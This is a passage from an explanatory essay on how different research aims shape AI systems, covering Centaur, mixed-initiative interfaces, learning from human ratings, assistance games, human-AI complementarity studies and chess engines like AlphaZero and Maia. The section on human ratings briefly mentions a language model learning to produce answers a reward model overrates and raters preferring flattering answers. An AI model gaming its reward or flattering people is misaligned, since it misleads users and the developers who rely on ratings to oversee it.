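The best-known modern defence of the second motive, borrowing from the mind to improve machines, is *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2017) by Brenden Lake, Tomer Ullman, Joshua Tenenbaum and Samuel Gershman. Deep learning had by then won the field's contests, but Lake and his colleagues argued that its programs recognised patterns, whereas people build models of cause and effect and use them to explain, imagine and plan.

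One of their examples is handwriting. People who see a single character from an unfamiliar alphabet can usually pick out another copy of it. In an earlier study by Lake, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum, people chose the wrong character out of 20 about 4.5 per cent of the time. A standard deep network was wrong 13.5 per cent of the time, a network designed for such comparisons 8 per cent, and the researchers' program 3.3 per cent. The program used a causal model of how people write. It treated each character as a sequence of pen strokes and searched for the sequence that could have produced the picture.

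The other main example in "Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People" is the video game Frostbite, in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes. A well-known deep network had practised each game for about 924 hours, while the human player it was compared with had practised for two. On Frostbite, the network still scored less than a tenth of what the human did. People can also switch to a new goal at once, such as losing as quickly as possible, but the network would have to train again.

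Lake and colleagues explained the difference partly by what people know before they start. Infants expect objects to persist when hidden and not to pass through one another (intuitive physics), and they expect other people to have goals (intuitive psychology). Someone playing Frostbite for the first time already assumes that the figure can fall into the water and that the bear wants to catch it. Lake and colleagues wanted machines to have this knowledge early, but left open whether programmers should build it in or machines should learn it.

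That openness makes their argument easier to reconcile with Sutton's preference for general methods. Sutton objects to building the knowledge in, and much of the progress since 2017 has come from learning. In 2021 the program EfficientZero beat the average human score across 26 Atari games after two hours of practice on each, but on Frostbite it scored less than a tenth as much as the human tester. Language models can now pick up many new tasks from a few examples, but only after training on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. Whether they learn as efficiently as people therefore depends on whether one counts that training, and the same question applies to human Frostbite players, who have had years to learn about ice and bears.

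### Centaur

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) describes a model called Centaur. The researchers built it by further training Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B to predict what people do in psychological experiments.

Their dataset, Psych-101, contains 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people in 160 experiments on subjects such as memory, learning and decision-making. The researchers rewrote every experiment by hand as text. A typical entry gives the instructions and then describes one person's session, choice by choice. The researchers trained Centaur to predict only the human choices, not the instructions. They left Llama's parameters unchanged and added new ones equal to 0.15 per cent of the original number. Training took about five days on one graphics processor.

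The researchers measured a model's fit to people's choices by its average negative log-likelihood, where lower is better. The score for each choice is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to what the person did. A model that gives two options equal probability scores 0.69. One that gives 10 per cent to what the person did scores 2.30 on that choice.

The main test of Centaur used the 10 per cent of participants whom the researchers had kept out of training. Three others used experiments that were not in the dataset. One replaced the spaceships in the dataset's version of the two-step task with magic carpets. In this task, the participant's first choice usually leads to a particular second choice, which may bring a reward. Another test added a third option to a familiar two-option game. The last used logical reasoning questions, a subject the researchers had deliberately left out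 of the dataset.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New participants, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Two-step task, new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Game with a third option | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

In the main test, Centaur predicted people's choices better than the existing cognitive models in all but one of the experiments where the researchers had such a model to compare. Its score of 0.44 means it typically gave the person's actual choice a probability of about 64 per cent, compared with 57 per cent for the cognitive models. It also predicted choices well in six other kinds of experiment that were not in its training data. Its uncertainty about each choice, measured by the spread of its probabilities, was a better predictor of people's response times than the same measure from Llama or the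 cognitive models.

Binz and colleagues also compared Centaur's internal activity with brain scans of 94 people doing the two-step task. Centaur's activity predicted the scans better than Llama's did, although neither model had been trained on brain data. Centaur's advantage was very small in a second comparison, which used scans of five people reading sentences.

The comparison with cognitive models was less even than it looks. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers normally fit a cognitive model to one person's choices and test it on that person's later choices. Binz and colleagues instead gave each cognitive model the same settings for every participant, while Centaur could read a participant's earlier choices and adapt to that person's habits. In the game with a third option, the cognitive model used settings from the two-option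 game and did only a little better than guessing, which would score 1.10.

### Prediction and explanation

Critics of Centaur most often question the value of prediction, not the model's scores. In The New York Times (2025), the cognitive scientist Olivia Guest called prediction "a red herring" because the researchers had used no theory of cognition to build the model. Another cognitive scientist, Gary Lupyan, said that the goal was understanding. *Centaur: A model without a theory* adds that Centaur lacks the most basic limits of a human mind and behaves wildly unlike a person when given absurd instructions. It also argues that Binz and colleagues did not test whether Centaur reproduces many of the effects that psychologists use to tell theories apart.

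Marcel Binz conceded part of this, telling the New York Times that Centaur did not yet provide a new theory, "at least not out of the box", but that he hoped it would serve as a benchmark for theories. In an example from the *Nature* paper, people chose between two products, each rated by four experts of differing reliability. DeepSeek-R1, another language model, suggested that they picked the product with more positive ratings and used the most reliable expert to break ties. This rule scored 181.7 on a measure of misfit that also penalises complexity, compared with 72.5 for Centaur.

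The researchers then looked at choices that Centaur predicted and the rule did not. In these, people had chosen a product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. The researchers replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of the two considerations, which scored 71.7 and is simple enough to read. They had used Centaur's unexplained predictions to find where their own explanation failed. This is a good counterexample to the claim that prediction is useless to theory, although the researchers still had to find the new explanation themselves, and this is one small experiment.

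Other researchers have questioned whether Centaur predicts people for the right reasons. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested it on the four tasks where it had best fitted human behaviour. They removed the instructions, replaced them with a command to always answer J, or deleted everything except the sequence of choices. Centaur still beat the cognitive models on all four tasks when the instructions were missing or misleading, and on two when only the choices were left. Liu and Ding concluded that it relies on statistical patterns in the answers and does not understand the tasks.

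The misleading instruction is weaker evidence than it seems, because the text still showed a participant who sometimes pressed another key, and a model trained to predict that participant would do better by ignoring the instruction. The test with only the choices left is more informative, because it shows how much of the score can come from habits such as repeating or alternating answers. Centaur did best with the original text in every case, so it was using some of the information that Liu and Ding removed. In Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute said that the work did not refute the wider programme but did "shift the burden of proof". The *Nature* authors had not responded to Live Science's request for comment by publication.

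Namazova and colleagues tested whether Centaur can produce human-like behaviour without a person's earlier choices to guide it. This is much harder than predicting the next choice. Suppose someone picks the left option 50 times and then, when the rewards change, picks the right one 50 times. A program that always predicts a repeat of the last choice will be correct 98 times out of 99, but if it plays the game itself it will never switch. Centaur had a similar problem in a game where the better option changed halfway through. It switched only weakly, and in some runs it kept choosing the option that was no longer rewarded. Llama, which was worse at prediction, switched more convincingly. The comparison data for this game came from a simple learning model, so it is not direct evidence about people.

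In the second game, which had human data, people explore more with six choices left than with one, and Centaur did not reproduce this. Binz and colleagues had reported that Centaur earned about as many points as people in the same game and explored to a similar extent. The two teams used different measures, and a program can match people's average score without matching the pattern within each game. On a card-sorting test that was not in its training data, Centaur made many more errors than people.

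These results matter for a proposal in *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) to use systems like Centaur to generate data from imaginary participants, such as a 30-year-old with strong obsessive-compulsive traits, so that researchers can try out an experiment before recruiting anyone. The paper says such data are often hard to distinguish from human behaviour, but that researchers must keep checking them against real people. Psych-101 contains little information about personality or age, as its creators acknowledge, so Centaur has had little chance to learn how that 30-year-old would differ from other people.

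Da Pelo and colleagues asked whether Centaur's special training was needed. They gave five other language models a description of the two-step task and compared their answers with 300 human decisions. Some came close to Centaur's fit. The researchers take this as evidence that a good fit does not show a human-like mechanism, which would follow if the five models work differently from people. But they could not read the models' probabilities directly, so they estimated them by asking each question 150 times. Because the models were set to give their most probable answer, this method reveals little about the probabilities of the alternatives.

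### Can a machine learn to be human-like?

Iris van Rooij, Guest and colleagues make a more sweeping argument in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024). They claim to prove that training a machine on human behaviour is not a feasible way to obtain human-like cognition, because finding the right program would take too long. They do not deny that thinking may be a form of computation.

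They imagine an engineer with unlimited access to examples of what people do in various situations. She needs a method that turns the examples into a program A, and the standard for success is low:

Pr[A(s) ∈ B(s)] ≥ |B(s)| / |B| + ε

Here s is a situation, B(s) is the set of things a person might do in it, and B is the set of all possible behaviours. If people would do any of 5 things out of a possible 100, the program only has to choose one of those 5 more than 5 per cent of the time, by some small margin ε. The engineer's method must also be fast, so the time it takes must not grow too quickly as situations become more complex. Exhaustive search is too slow because 300 yes-or-no features can be combined in more ways than there are atoms in the observable universe.

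Van Rooij and colleagues show that a fast method for this problem would also solve another problem quickly, one that mathematicians had already proved to be NP-hard. An NP-hard problem is at least as difficult as a large family of problems for which nobody has found a fast general method, and most experts believe none exists. If they are right, the engineer's method does not exist either. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that the systems that companies will build soon are at best "decoys", which look human-like only where someone has happened to test them.

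The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy replied in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024) that the proof depends on an unjustified assumption about the data. The proof shows that no fast method works for every possible pattern of situations and behaviours, but an engineer needs a method only for the human pattern. School timetabling is also NP-hard in general, yet software can do it every year because real timetables are rarely the worst cases.

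Guerzhoy sees two obstacles to repairing the proof. Someone would have to define "human-like" precisely enough to show that human behaviour is among the hard cases. They would also have to consider which patterns a particular learning system learns easily, since every such system learns some more easily than others. Centaur cannot settle the dispute, because its successes come from a few kinds of experiment that researchers could write down as text, while van Rooij and colleagues' argument is about human behaviour in general.

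## Building systems that help people

The third hospital team wants doctors to miss fewer cases, so it has to study the doctors as well as the disease. Two groups of researchers have taken up the programme of Licklider and Engelbart. Researchers in human-computer interaction design tools around the people who will use them. Some machine learning researchers try to train systems to be helpful, which requires a reward that represents what a person wants.

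### Designing around users

An HCI team at the hospital would begin by watching doctors on the ward. It might notice that they read test results on a phone between patients, which rules out any warning that takes a minute to read. The team would then sketch a few screens, ask some doctors to use them on old cases, and change whatever caused confusion. It would write the full program and run a trial only after several rounds of this.

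Ben Shneiderman describes how he came to these methods in Issues in Science and Technology's *Human-Centered AI*. He trained in mathematics and physics, and the psychologist Richard Mayer taught him to run experiments on people. He now combines laboratory experiments with observation, usability studies and case studies that follow users at their own work for weeks.

*SPHERE* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a guide to reporting such evaluations, gives the example of AngleKindling, a tool that suggests angles for news stories. Its developers asked 12 professional journalists to try it and an older tool in sessions of up to an hour. They varied which tool came first, because practice alone might make people do better with the second. They measured how many angles were worth pursuing, how much mental effort the work took and how helpful the journalists found each tool. AngleKindling did better,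 and interviews showed where it still failed. Such a short trial can't show whether the journalists would still use AngleKindling a month later.

### Direct control or delegation

Shneiderman coined the term "direct manipulation" in 1982 for interfaces in which people act on visible objects by pointing at them, see the effect at once and can undo it. Pattie Maes, of the MIT Media Lab, built software agents that learned a user's habits and acted without waiting for instructions. In *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents*, Shneiderman and Maes (1997) debated which approach software should take.

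Shneiderman showed a chart of 4,700 young offenders that plotted the number of days officials took to decide on a treatment plan against each offender's age. The rules allowed 25 days, and many dots were far above that. Some dots formed unexpected lines, which his team first took for a bug. Clicking on them revealed that police in one county had brought in all these youths on the same day for possessing narcotics. Shneiderman doubted that anyone could program an agent to anticipate every pattern that the eye picks up in a tenth of a second.

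Maes answered that such displays need orderly data and trained users, while the World Wide Web was disorderly and most of its users had no training. She added that people had too much to keep track of and would have to delegate, just as she would want a mechanic to repair her car's engine even if she had a perfect interface for doing it herself. One of her group's agents could sell a second-hand CD, starting at $12 and accepting no less than $9.

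Shneiderman worried mainly about responsibility. He wanted users to be able to predict what a system would do and to answer for the result. He said that operators in cockpits and nuclear control rooms tend to switch off an automatic system in an emergency when they are unsure how it will behave, even if it could help them.

Maes and Shneiderman both made concessions. Maes agreed that an agent needs a good direct interface alongside it, and that users must be able to understand the agent and bypass it. Shneiderman conceded "half a point" on programs that adapt to their users. He accepted adaptation below the surface, as when a car engine adjusts its fuel mixture without changing what the pedal does.

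Maes suggested that the remaining disagreement came from the problems they had each chosen, and this seems largely right. An official who studies court records all day can learn a complicated display, and a bad film recommendation does almost no harm. But her explanation leaves out untrained users for whom a mistake could do serious harm, such as patients managing their own medicines at home. Neither speaker described an experiment in which the same people did one job both ways, although Shneiderman ended by pleading for studies of real users.

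### When software should act, ask or wait

Eric Horvitz, then at Microsoft Research, thought the two sides could be combined. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), he set out a rule for when a program should take the initiative and tried it in LookOut, an assistant for email and calendars. When a user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that she wanted to schedule something. It could then fill in an appointment, ask whether she wanted one, or wait. It had learned to make these estimates from about 1,000 messages, half of which concerned appointments.

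Horvitz's rule is to choose the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. For acting, the formula is:

EU(act) = p × u(act, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(act, unwanted)

Here p is the probability that the user wants the service, and each u is the value to the user of one outcome, on a scale from 0 to 1. The formulas for asking and waiting have the same form. Suppose the values are these:

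| Option | Value if she wants help | Value if she does not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Act | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Wait | 0.5 | 1.0 |

If the probability that the user wants the calendar window is 0.6, acting is worth 0.6, asking 0.8 and waiting 0.7, so the program should ask. It should wait when the probability is below 0.4 and act when it is above 0.8. These thresholds depend on the situation. On a large screen, an unwanted window covers less of the user's work, so the value of acting wrongly might rise from 0 to 0.4. The program should then act when the probability is above about 0.67.

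Horvitz found that people took longer to accept help when messages were longer, so LookOut waited longer before offering it. If LookOut couldn't identify the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the right week and left the rest to the user.

The rule depends on numbers that are hard to get. LookOut came with default values, and users could set their own, but few people know how many unwanted windows they would accept for one useful appointment. The probabilities must also be accurate. If LookOut assigns a probability of 0.9 to messages for which users want help only half the time, it will act when it should ask. Horvitz reported timing data from several users but no trial of whether LookOut saved them time overall. The approach has been influential as a way of thinking about software that takes the initiative, and course slides by Mutlu still call it the foundational framework for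 such software.

### High automation with high control

The 1997 debate largely treated automation and human control as a trade-off. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank had done the same in a widely used scale they published in 1978. Its ten levels run from human control to computer autonomy, so each step towards automation takes some control away from the person. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, Shneiderman (2020) put automation and human control on separate axes and argued that designers should aim for a high level of both.

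One of Shneiderman's examples is the digital camera, which contains a good deal of AI but lets users take the picture they want. However, the automation in his own camera in 1997 gave control only to someone who knew what it did. Alan Wexelblat used the camera to photograph the speakers during one of Shneiderman's debates with Maes. He didn't know that it focused on whatever was in the centre of the frame, and almost all the pictures were out of focus.

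The camera shows that high automation and high control can coexist. This combination works because photographers care about the picture, not the lens settings, and can look at the result and try again. An agent that takes hundreds of steps before reporting back is a harder case, since the user may not know which steps to check. Shneiderman also claimed that designs with high levels of both are more likely to be reliable, safe and trustworthy, but that depends on the design, so each one needs testing.

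Designers still disagree about whether to treat AI as a tool or a teammate. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, Xu (2026) accepts that a system may be a collaborator, provided that a person leads and keeps final authority. Critics including Shneiderman fear that calling AI a teammate will weaken that authority. What the person can see, predict and undo seems to matter more than what the system is called.

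### Learning from human ratings

A program cannot check whether an answer was helpful the way it can check a sum. Developers therefore ask people to compare outputs, and then they train a second network to predict people's choices.

In the influential paper *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Paul Christiano and colleagues trained a simulated robot to do a backflip without a formula for a good one. They showed a person pairs of short video clips of the robot and asked which was closer to a backflip. The robot could do one after about 900 comparisons.

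With a language model, the procedure goes like this:

1. The model writes two or more answers to the same request, and a person says which is better.
2. Developers train a reward model, a network that gives each answer a number, to predict these choices.
3. They use reinforcement learning to make the language model produce answers that get higher numbers.

The reward model usually turns a difference between two numbers into a probability:

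P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

If the reward model gives answers A and B the same score, it predicts a 50 per cent chance that a rater will prefer A. If A's score is higher by 1, the predicted chance is 73 per cent. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the raters' choices as well as possible. Developers often also penalise the language model for moving too far from its starting point, because it may otherwise learn to produce answers that the reward model overrates.

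In *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022), Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI reported that raters preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained with human feedback, to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. This suggests that much of what people wanted from a language model did not require a larger one.

A rating still measures the answer rather than its effect. A rater can say that a diagnosis reads well without knowing whether it would help a doctor treat the patient better. People may also prefer answers that flatter them. For the third hospital team, ratings are therefore a convenient substitute for counting the cases that doctors miss, and the team would have to check that higher ratings go with fewer missed cases.

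### A reward that only the person knows

Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approached the problem from theory in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). They described an assistance game, in which a person and a machine receive the same reward but only the person knows what earns it. Both try to maximise:

E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, hₜ, mₜ; θ)]

At each step t, s is the situation, h is the person's action and m is the machine's. The reward r also depends on θ, which represents the person's preferences and is hidden from the machine. The factor γ gives later rewards less weight, Σ adds the rewards across steps, and E is the average over what the machine is unsure of. The program in Horvitz's rule is unsure whether the user wants one particular service, while the machine here is unsure about her values, which gives it a reason to watch her, ask questions and hold back from actions she might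 dislike.

In one of the paper's examples, a person and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The robot at first considers every θ from 0 to 1 equally likely. It watches the person make two items, then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

If θ is 0.49, the person slightly prefers staples, which are worth 0.51 each to her. Working alone, she would make two staples, worth 1.02, because one of each item is worth only 1.00. But a robot that sees two staples will make 90 more, and the 92 staples will be worth 46.92. If she makes one of each, the robot can infer that she has no strong preference and make 50 of each, which brings the total to 51. She therefore does better by giving up 0.02 at the start to teach the robot that her preference is weak. A robot that assumed she was doing the task as well as possible would misunderstand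 people who teach in this way.

The example works because the person and the robot interpret her choice in the same way. Real people do not calculate thresholds when they choose, so a researcher has to specify how a person's behaviour depends on her preferences. If that model is wrong, the machine may confidently learn the wrong preferences. The calculations also become extremely long in realistic settings, so for years researchers solved only small assistance games. In *AssistanceZero* (2025), Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant for the building game Minecraft that had to infer its partner's goal from more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possibilities. People who worked with it needed fewer actions to finish their buildings. A building game is still much simpler than a hospital, where patients, doctors and managers may all want different things.

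### Training with copies and with people

Even a machine that knows the goal can be a poor partner, as Micah Carroll and colleagues showed in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019). They used a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a small kitchen, put onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, then plate and serve it. Both cooks get the same points, so their goals do not conflict.

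Some of the agents learned by playing with copies of themselves, a method that had produced champions at Go. It suits competitive games because an opponent who plays worse than the copy only makes winning easier. But in a cooperative game, a partner's unexpected move can ruin the plan. If two copies have learned to move clockwise around a narrow kitchen, a person who walks the other way will block the agent, which has never practised getting out of the way.

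Agents trained with copies of themselves scored very well with those copies and much worse with people. Agents trained with a program that imitated recorded human play generally did better with real partners. *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021), by DJ Strouse and colleagues, describes an agent trained with many different artificial partners, including unskilled ones saved early in their own training. It worked better with people than an agent trained with an imitation of human play. Human data may therefore be unnecessary, but a helpful agent needs practice with partners unlike itself.

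### Why the most accurate model may not help most

Researchers call it complementarity when a person and an AI system together do better than either alone. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) traces the current interest in it to 2021 work by Gagan Bansal and colleagues. A small example shows how complementarity can favour a less accurate model.

Suppose a doctor diagnoses 80 of 100 cases correctly and can choose between two models. Model A is right on 90, but nobody can predict which ones it will get wrong. Model B is right on 86. It gets 78 of the 80 ordinary cases right but only 8 of the 20 unusual ones, and the doctor can tell which cases are unusual.

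| Arrangement | Ordinary cases (80) | Odd cases (20) | Total correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doctor alone | 64 | 16 | 80 |
| Model B alone | 78 | 8 | 86 |
| Model A alone | not separated | not separated | 90 |
| Model B, with the doctor taking the odd cases | 78 | 16 | 94 |

She can't improve on Model A in the same way. It is right 90 per cent of the time and she is right 80 per cent of the time, so if she takes over 20 of its cases at random, the expected total falls to 88. She does best by accepting all of Model A's answers. Model A would score higher on a benchmark, but the hospital would do better with Model B.

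This advantage is easily lost. If the odd cases are hard for people too and the doctor gets only half of them right, the total with Model B is 88. If she notices only 10 of the 20 odd cases but still gets 80 per cent of those right, she gets 8 right, Model B gets 4 of the other 10, and the total is 90, the same as for Model A alone. A new version of Model A that got 95 right would do better than the doctor and Model B together even if she noticed every odd case, so the hospital would have to repeat the comparison whenever a better model appeared.

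In *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (2021), Bansal and colleagues trained models to maximise the expected result of the person and model together, and showed that the most accurate model was not always the best one for the team. Their calculations assumed that the person decides sensibly when to accept the model's advice. Experiments with real people are needed to find out how often that is true.

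### How person and machine do together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the person alone, the AI system alone and the two together. The paper converts 370 results from these experiments to Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. If the standard deviation is 10 points, a g of −0.23 means a loss of about 2.3 points.

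People working with AI did better than people alone, with an average effect size (g) of 0.64. But they did worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better, with an average g of −0.23 (95 per cent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). One of the researchers told MIT Sloan that many people would have expected the combination to be quite a bit better.

| Experiments | Combination compared with the better of the two (g) |
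| --- | --- |
| All | −0.23 |
| Choosing among fixed options | −0.27 |
| Creating text, images or other open-ended work | +0.19 |
| Person better than AI when each works alone | +0.46 |
| AI better than person when each works alone | −0.54 |

The result for creative work came from only 34 measurements and could be due to chance, although its difference from the result for decisions was statistically significant. Whether the person or the AI was better alone had a clearer effect. In one study, people working alone identified 81 per cent of bird pictures correctly and the AI 73 per cent, while together they reached 90 per cent. When the same researchers used the same design for spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73 per cent of the time, people 55 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging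 when to trust the machine.

In more than 95 per cent of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's suggestion. Only three experiments assigned different parts of a task to the person and the machine in advance, as in the example with Model B. Their average gain was small and could be due to chance. The meta-analysis therefore mainly shows that giving people a suggestion and letting them overrule it is often a poor way to combine people and AI.

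The relevant comparison depends on the choice the user faces. If a hospital could lawfully use the AI alone, it should want to know whether adding a doctor makes the results worse. If a doctor must decide anyway, it matters more how doctors with AI compare with doctors alone, and the evidence favours AI help. The size of that benefit is uncertain, because the researchers found signs that studies with favourable results were more likely to be published. Average accuracy can also fail to reflect the benefit of involving a person if she prevents a few very serious errors.

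In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) replied that most of the experiments gave people little chance to learn which cases the AI was reliable on. The typical study had one session, about 30 cases and no practice. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions in which participants were shown the correct answer after each case. When participants got explanations from the AI but no correct answers, the average g was −0.31. When they got both, the average was +0.3, but that estimate came from 24 results and its interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48.

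This is a plausible reason why explanations alone did not help in the original analysis. A doctor can't tell whether a persuasive explanation is reliable until she learns how some of the cases turned out. However, no study had tested the same task with and without providing the correct answers, so the studies that provided them may have differed in other ways. Hospitals may also learn the true diagnosis only after months, or never, which would make it hard to give doctors the correct answers.

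*Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the original meta-analysis found no overall effect in either direction among studies from 2022–23, so newer AI systems might have changed the result. But *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) found a loss again in a largely new set of experiments, all with generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content). People with AI did better than people alone, with an average g of 0.53 across 1,955 results from 420 papers. Only 171 of those results included a test of the AI alone, and in these the combination did worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI, with an average g of −0.35.

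AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some of the data may be wrong. The same team also did the first analysis. The most useful clue for designers is that combinations of a person and an AI did better when the two handled different parts of a task. Because the analysis compared different studies, it cannot show that dividing the work caused the improvement, but that is what we would expect from the example with Model B.

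## Do researchers' aims decide what gets built?

The three hospital teams are invented, so they cannot show how much different aims change a program. Chess is a better test because, under the same rules, researchers have written programs to win, to predict people's moves and to work with a weaker partner.

### One game and three aims

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built AlphaZero to win. According to Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, it began with the rules, random settings and no human games, and learned by playing against itself. Its neural network takes a position and produces a probability for each move and a prediction of the result. A search program then explores possible continuations, mostly those the network rates highly, and picks a move. After each game, the training program adjusts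 the network to reduce this quantity:

(z − v)² − Σ πₐ ln pₐ

Here z is the result (1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss) and v is the result the network predicted. For each possible move a, pₐ is the probability the network gave it and πₐ is the share of the search that went to it. The first part is large when the network misjudges who will win, and the second is large when it gives low probabilities to moves that the search favoured. The full formula also adds a penalty for extreme settings. As the network's predictions improve, the search gets stronger and gives the network better moves to learn from.

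DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's specialised AI chips to generate the games AlphaZero trained on. After four hours of training, AlphaZero played better than Stockfish, the champion program of 2016. In a 100-game match it won 28 games and drew the rest, although some critics objected to the match conditions.

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, used the same kind of network for Maia but gave it different moves to imitate. In the formula, πₐ becomes 1 for the move a person played and 0 for all the others, so the second part reduces to −ln p, the score used to train Centaur. They trained nine versions of Maia, each on 12 million games between players of similar rating on the website Lichess. Leela, an open-source re-creation of AlphaZero, can go from random moves to superhuman strength by playing that many games against itself, so a shortage of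 training games does not explain why Maia plays like an amateur.

Maia is judged by how often it predicts the move a person made in a game it has not seen. Its best version was right 52.9 per cent of the time, against at most 46 per cent for Leela and 41 per cent for Stockfish. A typical position has 20 or more legal moves, so a random guess would be right at most about 5 per cent of the time. Each version of Maia did best on players rated close to those it had learned from. Stockfish could not be adjusted to match a player's level in this way. Limiting how far ahead it searched made it weaker but its play no more like a human's, and its strongest settings best predicted players of almost every level, including weak ones. Adding search, which AlphaZero depends on, made Maia's predictions 5 to 10 percentage points less accurate.

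The third aim is to build AI that is a good partner. *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues, 2024) used a version of chess in which each side has a strong and a weak player, and a coin toss before every move decides which of them plays it. The weak player was the lowest-rated version of Maia, which imitates people weaker than about four-fifths of Lichess users.

Suppose one move gives the team a 90 per cent chance of winning if the strong player makes the team's next move, but only 40 per cent if the weak one does, because the follow-up is hard to find. A quieter move gives 75 and 65 per cent. An engine that evaluates moves as if it will play on alone chooses the first move. But if a fair coin decides who makes the team's next move, the team's average chance of winning is 65 per cent with the first move and 70 with the quieter one, so the quieter move is better.

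Hamade and colleagues built three programs for this game. The "expector" makes roughly the calculation above, looking two moves ahead and using a copy of Maia to simulate the weak players. The "tree" program adds a search to Maia's estimates of which moves are good. The "attuned" program is Leela with further training on 10,000 games played by teams of Leela and Maia. Each program teamed up with Maia against Leela and another Maia, and then played ordinary chess against Leela. The scores count a draw as half a win.

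| Program | Score with a weak partner, against Leela with the same partner | Score in ordinary chess against Leela |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expector | 66.5% | 14.0% |
| Attuned | 55.0% | 12.5% |
| Tree | 56.5% | 0.5% |
| Maia | 7.5% | 0.0% |

All three were much worse at chess than Leela but better partners. The last row rules out the explanation that any weaker program would work better with a weak partner. In the expector's games, its own moves lowered its team's winning probability by an average of 1.37 percentage points, compared with 1.16 for Leela's moves. But the expector's weak partner lost only 3.37 points per move, while Leela's lost 4.21.

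Some of that difference came from setting traps for the weak player on the other side. The expector scored 62.5 per cent when Hamade and colleagues changed it so that it only set traps, and 57 per cent when it only tried to help its partner. The lower figure is more relevant to a hospital, where there is no opponent to trap. The results also depended on the partner. The expector's median score was 53.3 per cent with programs imitating 23 individual Lichess players. It lost, scoring 44 per cent, with a weakened Stockfish that played about as well as the weak Maia but in a different style.

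No people took part in these games. In a 2025 study, *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals*, 21 club players shared a side with an AI partner, but the partner was an ordinary Maia rather than one of these programs.

The three aims led to different training data, different objectives and programs that do badly at one another's tasks, but they did not require different kinds of network. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) designed one network for chess and trained it twice. The version trained on human games, Maia-3, predicted 57.1 per cent of moves on a standard test, and *Matilda* (2026) calls it the most accurate predictor of human moves so far. The version trained on Leela's games against itself made Leela more than 100 rating points stronger, which raises its expected score against the old version from 50 to about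 64 per cent. Monroe and colleagues conclude that human compatibility and strength "need not be opposing goals". That is true of the design, but they still had to train two separate models.

A technique's usefulness can also depend on details of the aim. Search made Maia worse, but Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024) used it in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* to help their program Allie give each opponent an even game. In online games against people rated from 1000 to 2600, Allie's playing strength differed from theirs by only 49 rating points on average.

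### One language model with several uses

In the test that Monroe and colleagues used, GPT-3.5, a general language model from OpenAI, predicted 53.7 per cent of the human moves, while the original Maia predicted 51.6 per cent. This suggests that a system can serve an aim its builders did not have, since nobody at OpenAI had set out to model amateur chess players. GPT-3.5 was presumably trained on many records of games, and predicting the next word of such a record means predicting a person's move.

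The comparison was not quite even, because GPT-3.5 was given the earlier moves of each game and this version of Maia was not. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg had found that recent moves add about three percentage points to Maia's accuracy, which is more than the gap between the two models. Still, GPT-3.5 did surprisingly well for a general model built without the aim of predicting human moves. Researchers who had that aim then did better with Maia-3, which has 79 million adjustable settings compared with GPT-3.5's 175 billion.

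Most developers, like the hospital teams, now start from a language model that could serve any of the three aims. The most expensive stage, training on text, is the same for all three.

Researchers' aims then enter through later training, and the attuned chess program shows that a little of it can change a lot. Hamade and colleagues needed about three hours of training to turn Leela into a better partner and a much worse player. They also trained a version only on Leela's moves in the team games, ignoring Maia's. This version scored 36.5 per cent against Leela in ordinary chess, compared with 12.5 per cent for the standard attuned program, but 52 per cent with a weak partner, compared with 55. Leela could be trained either way, so the developers had to choose which score they cared about.

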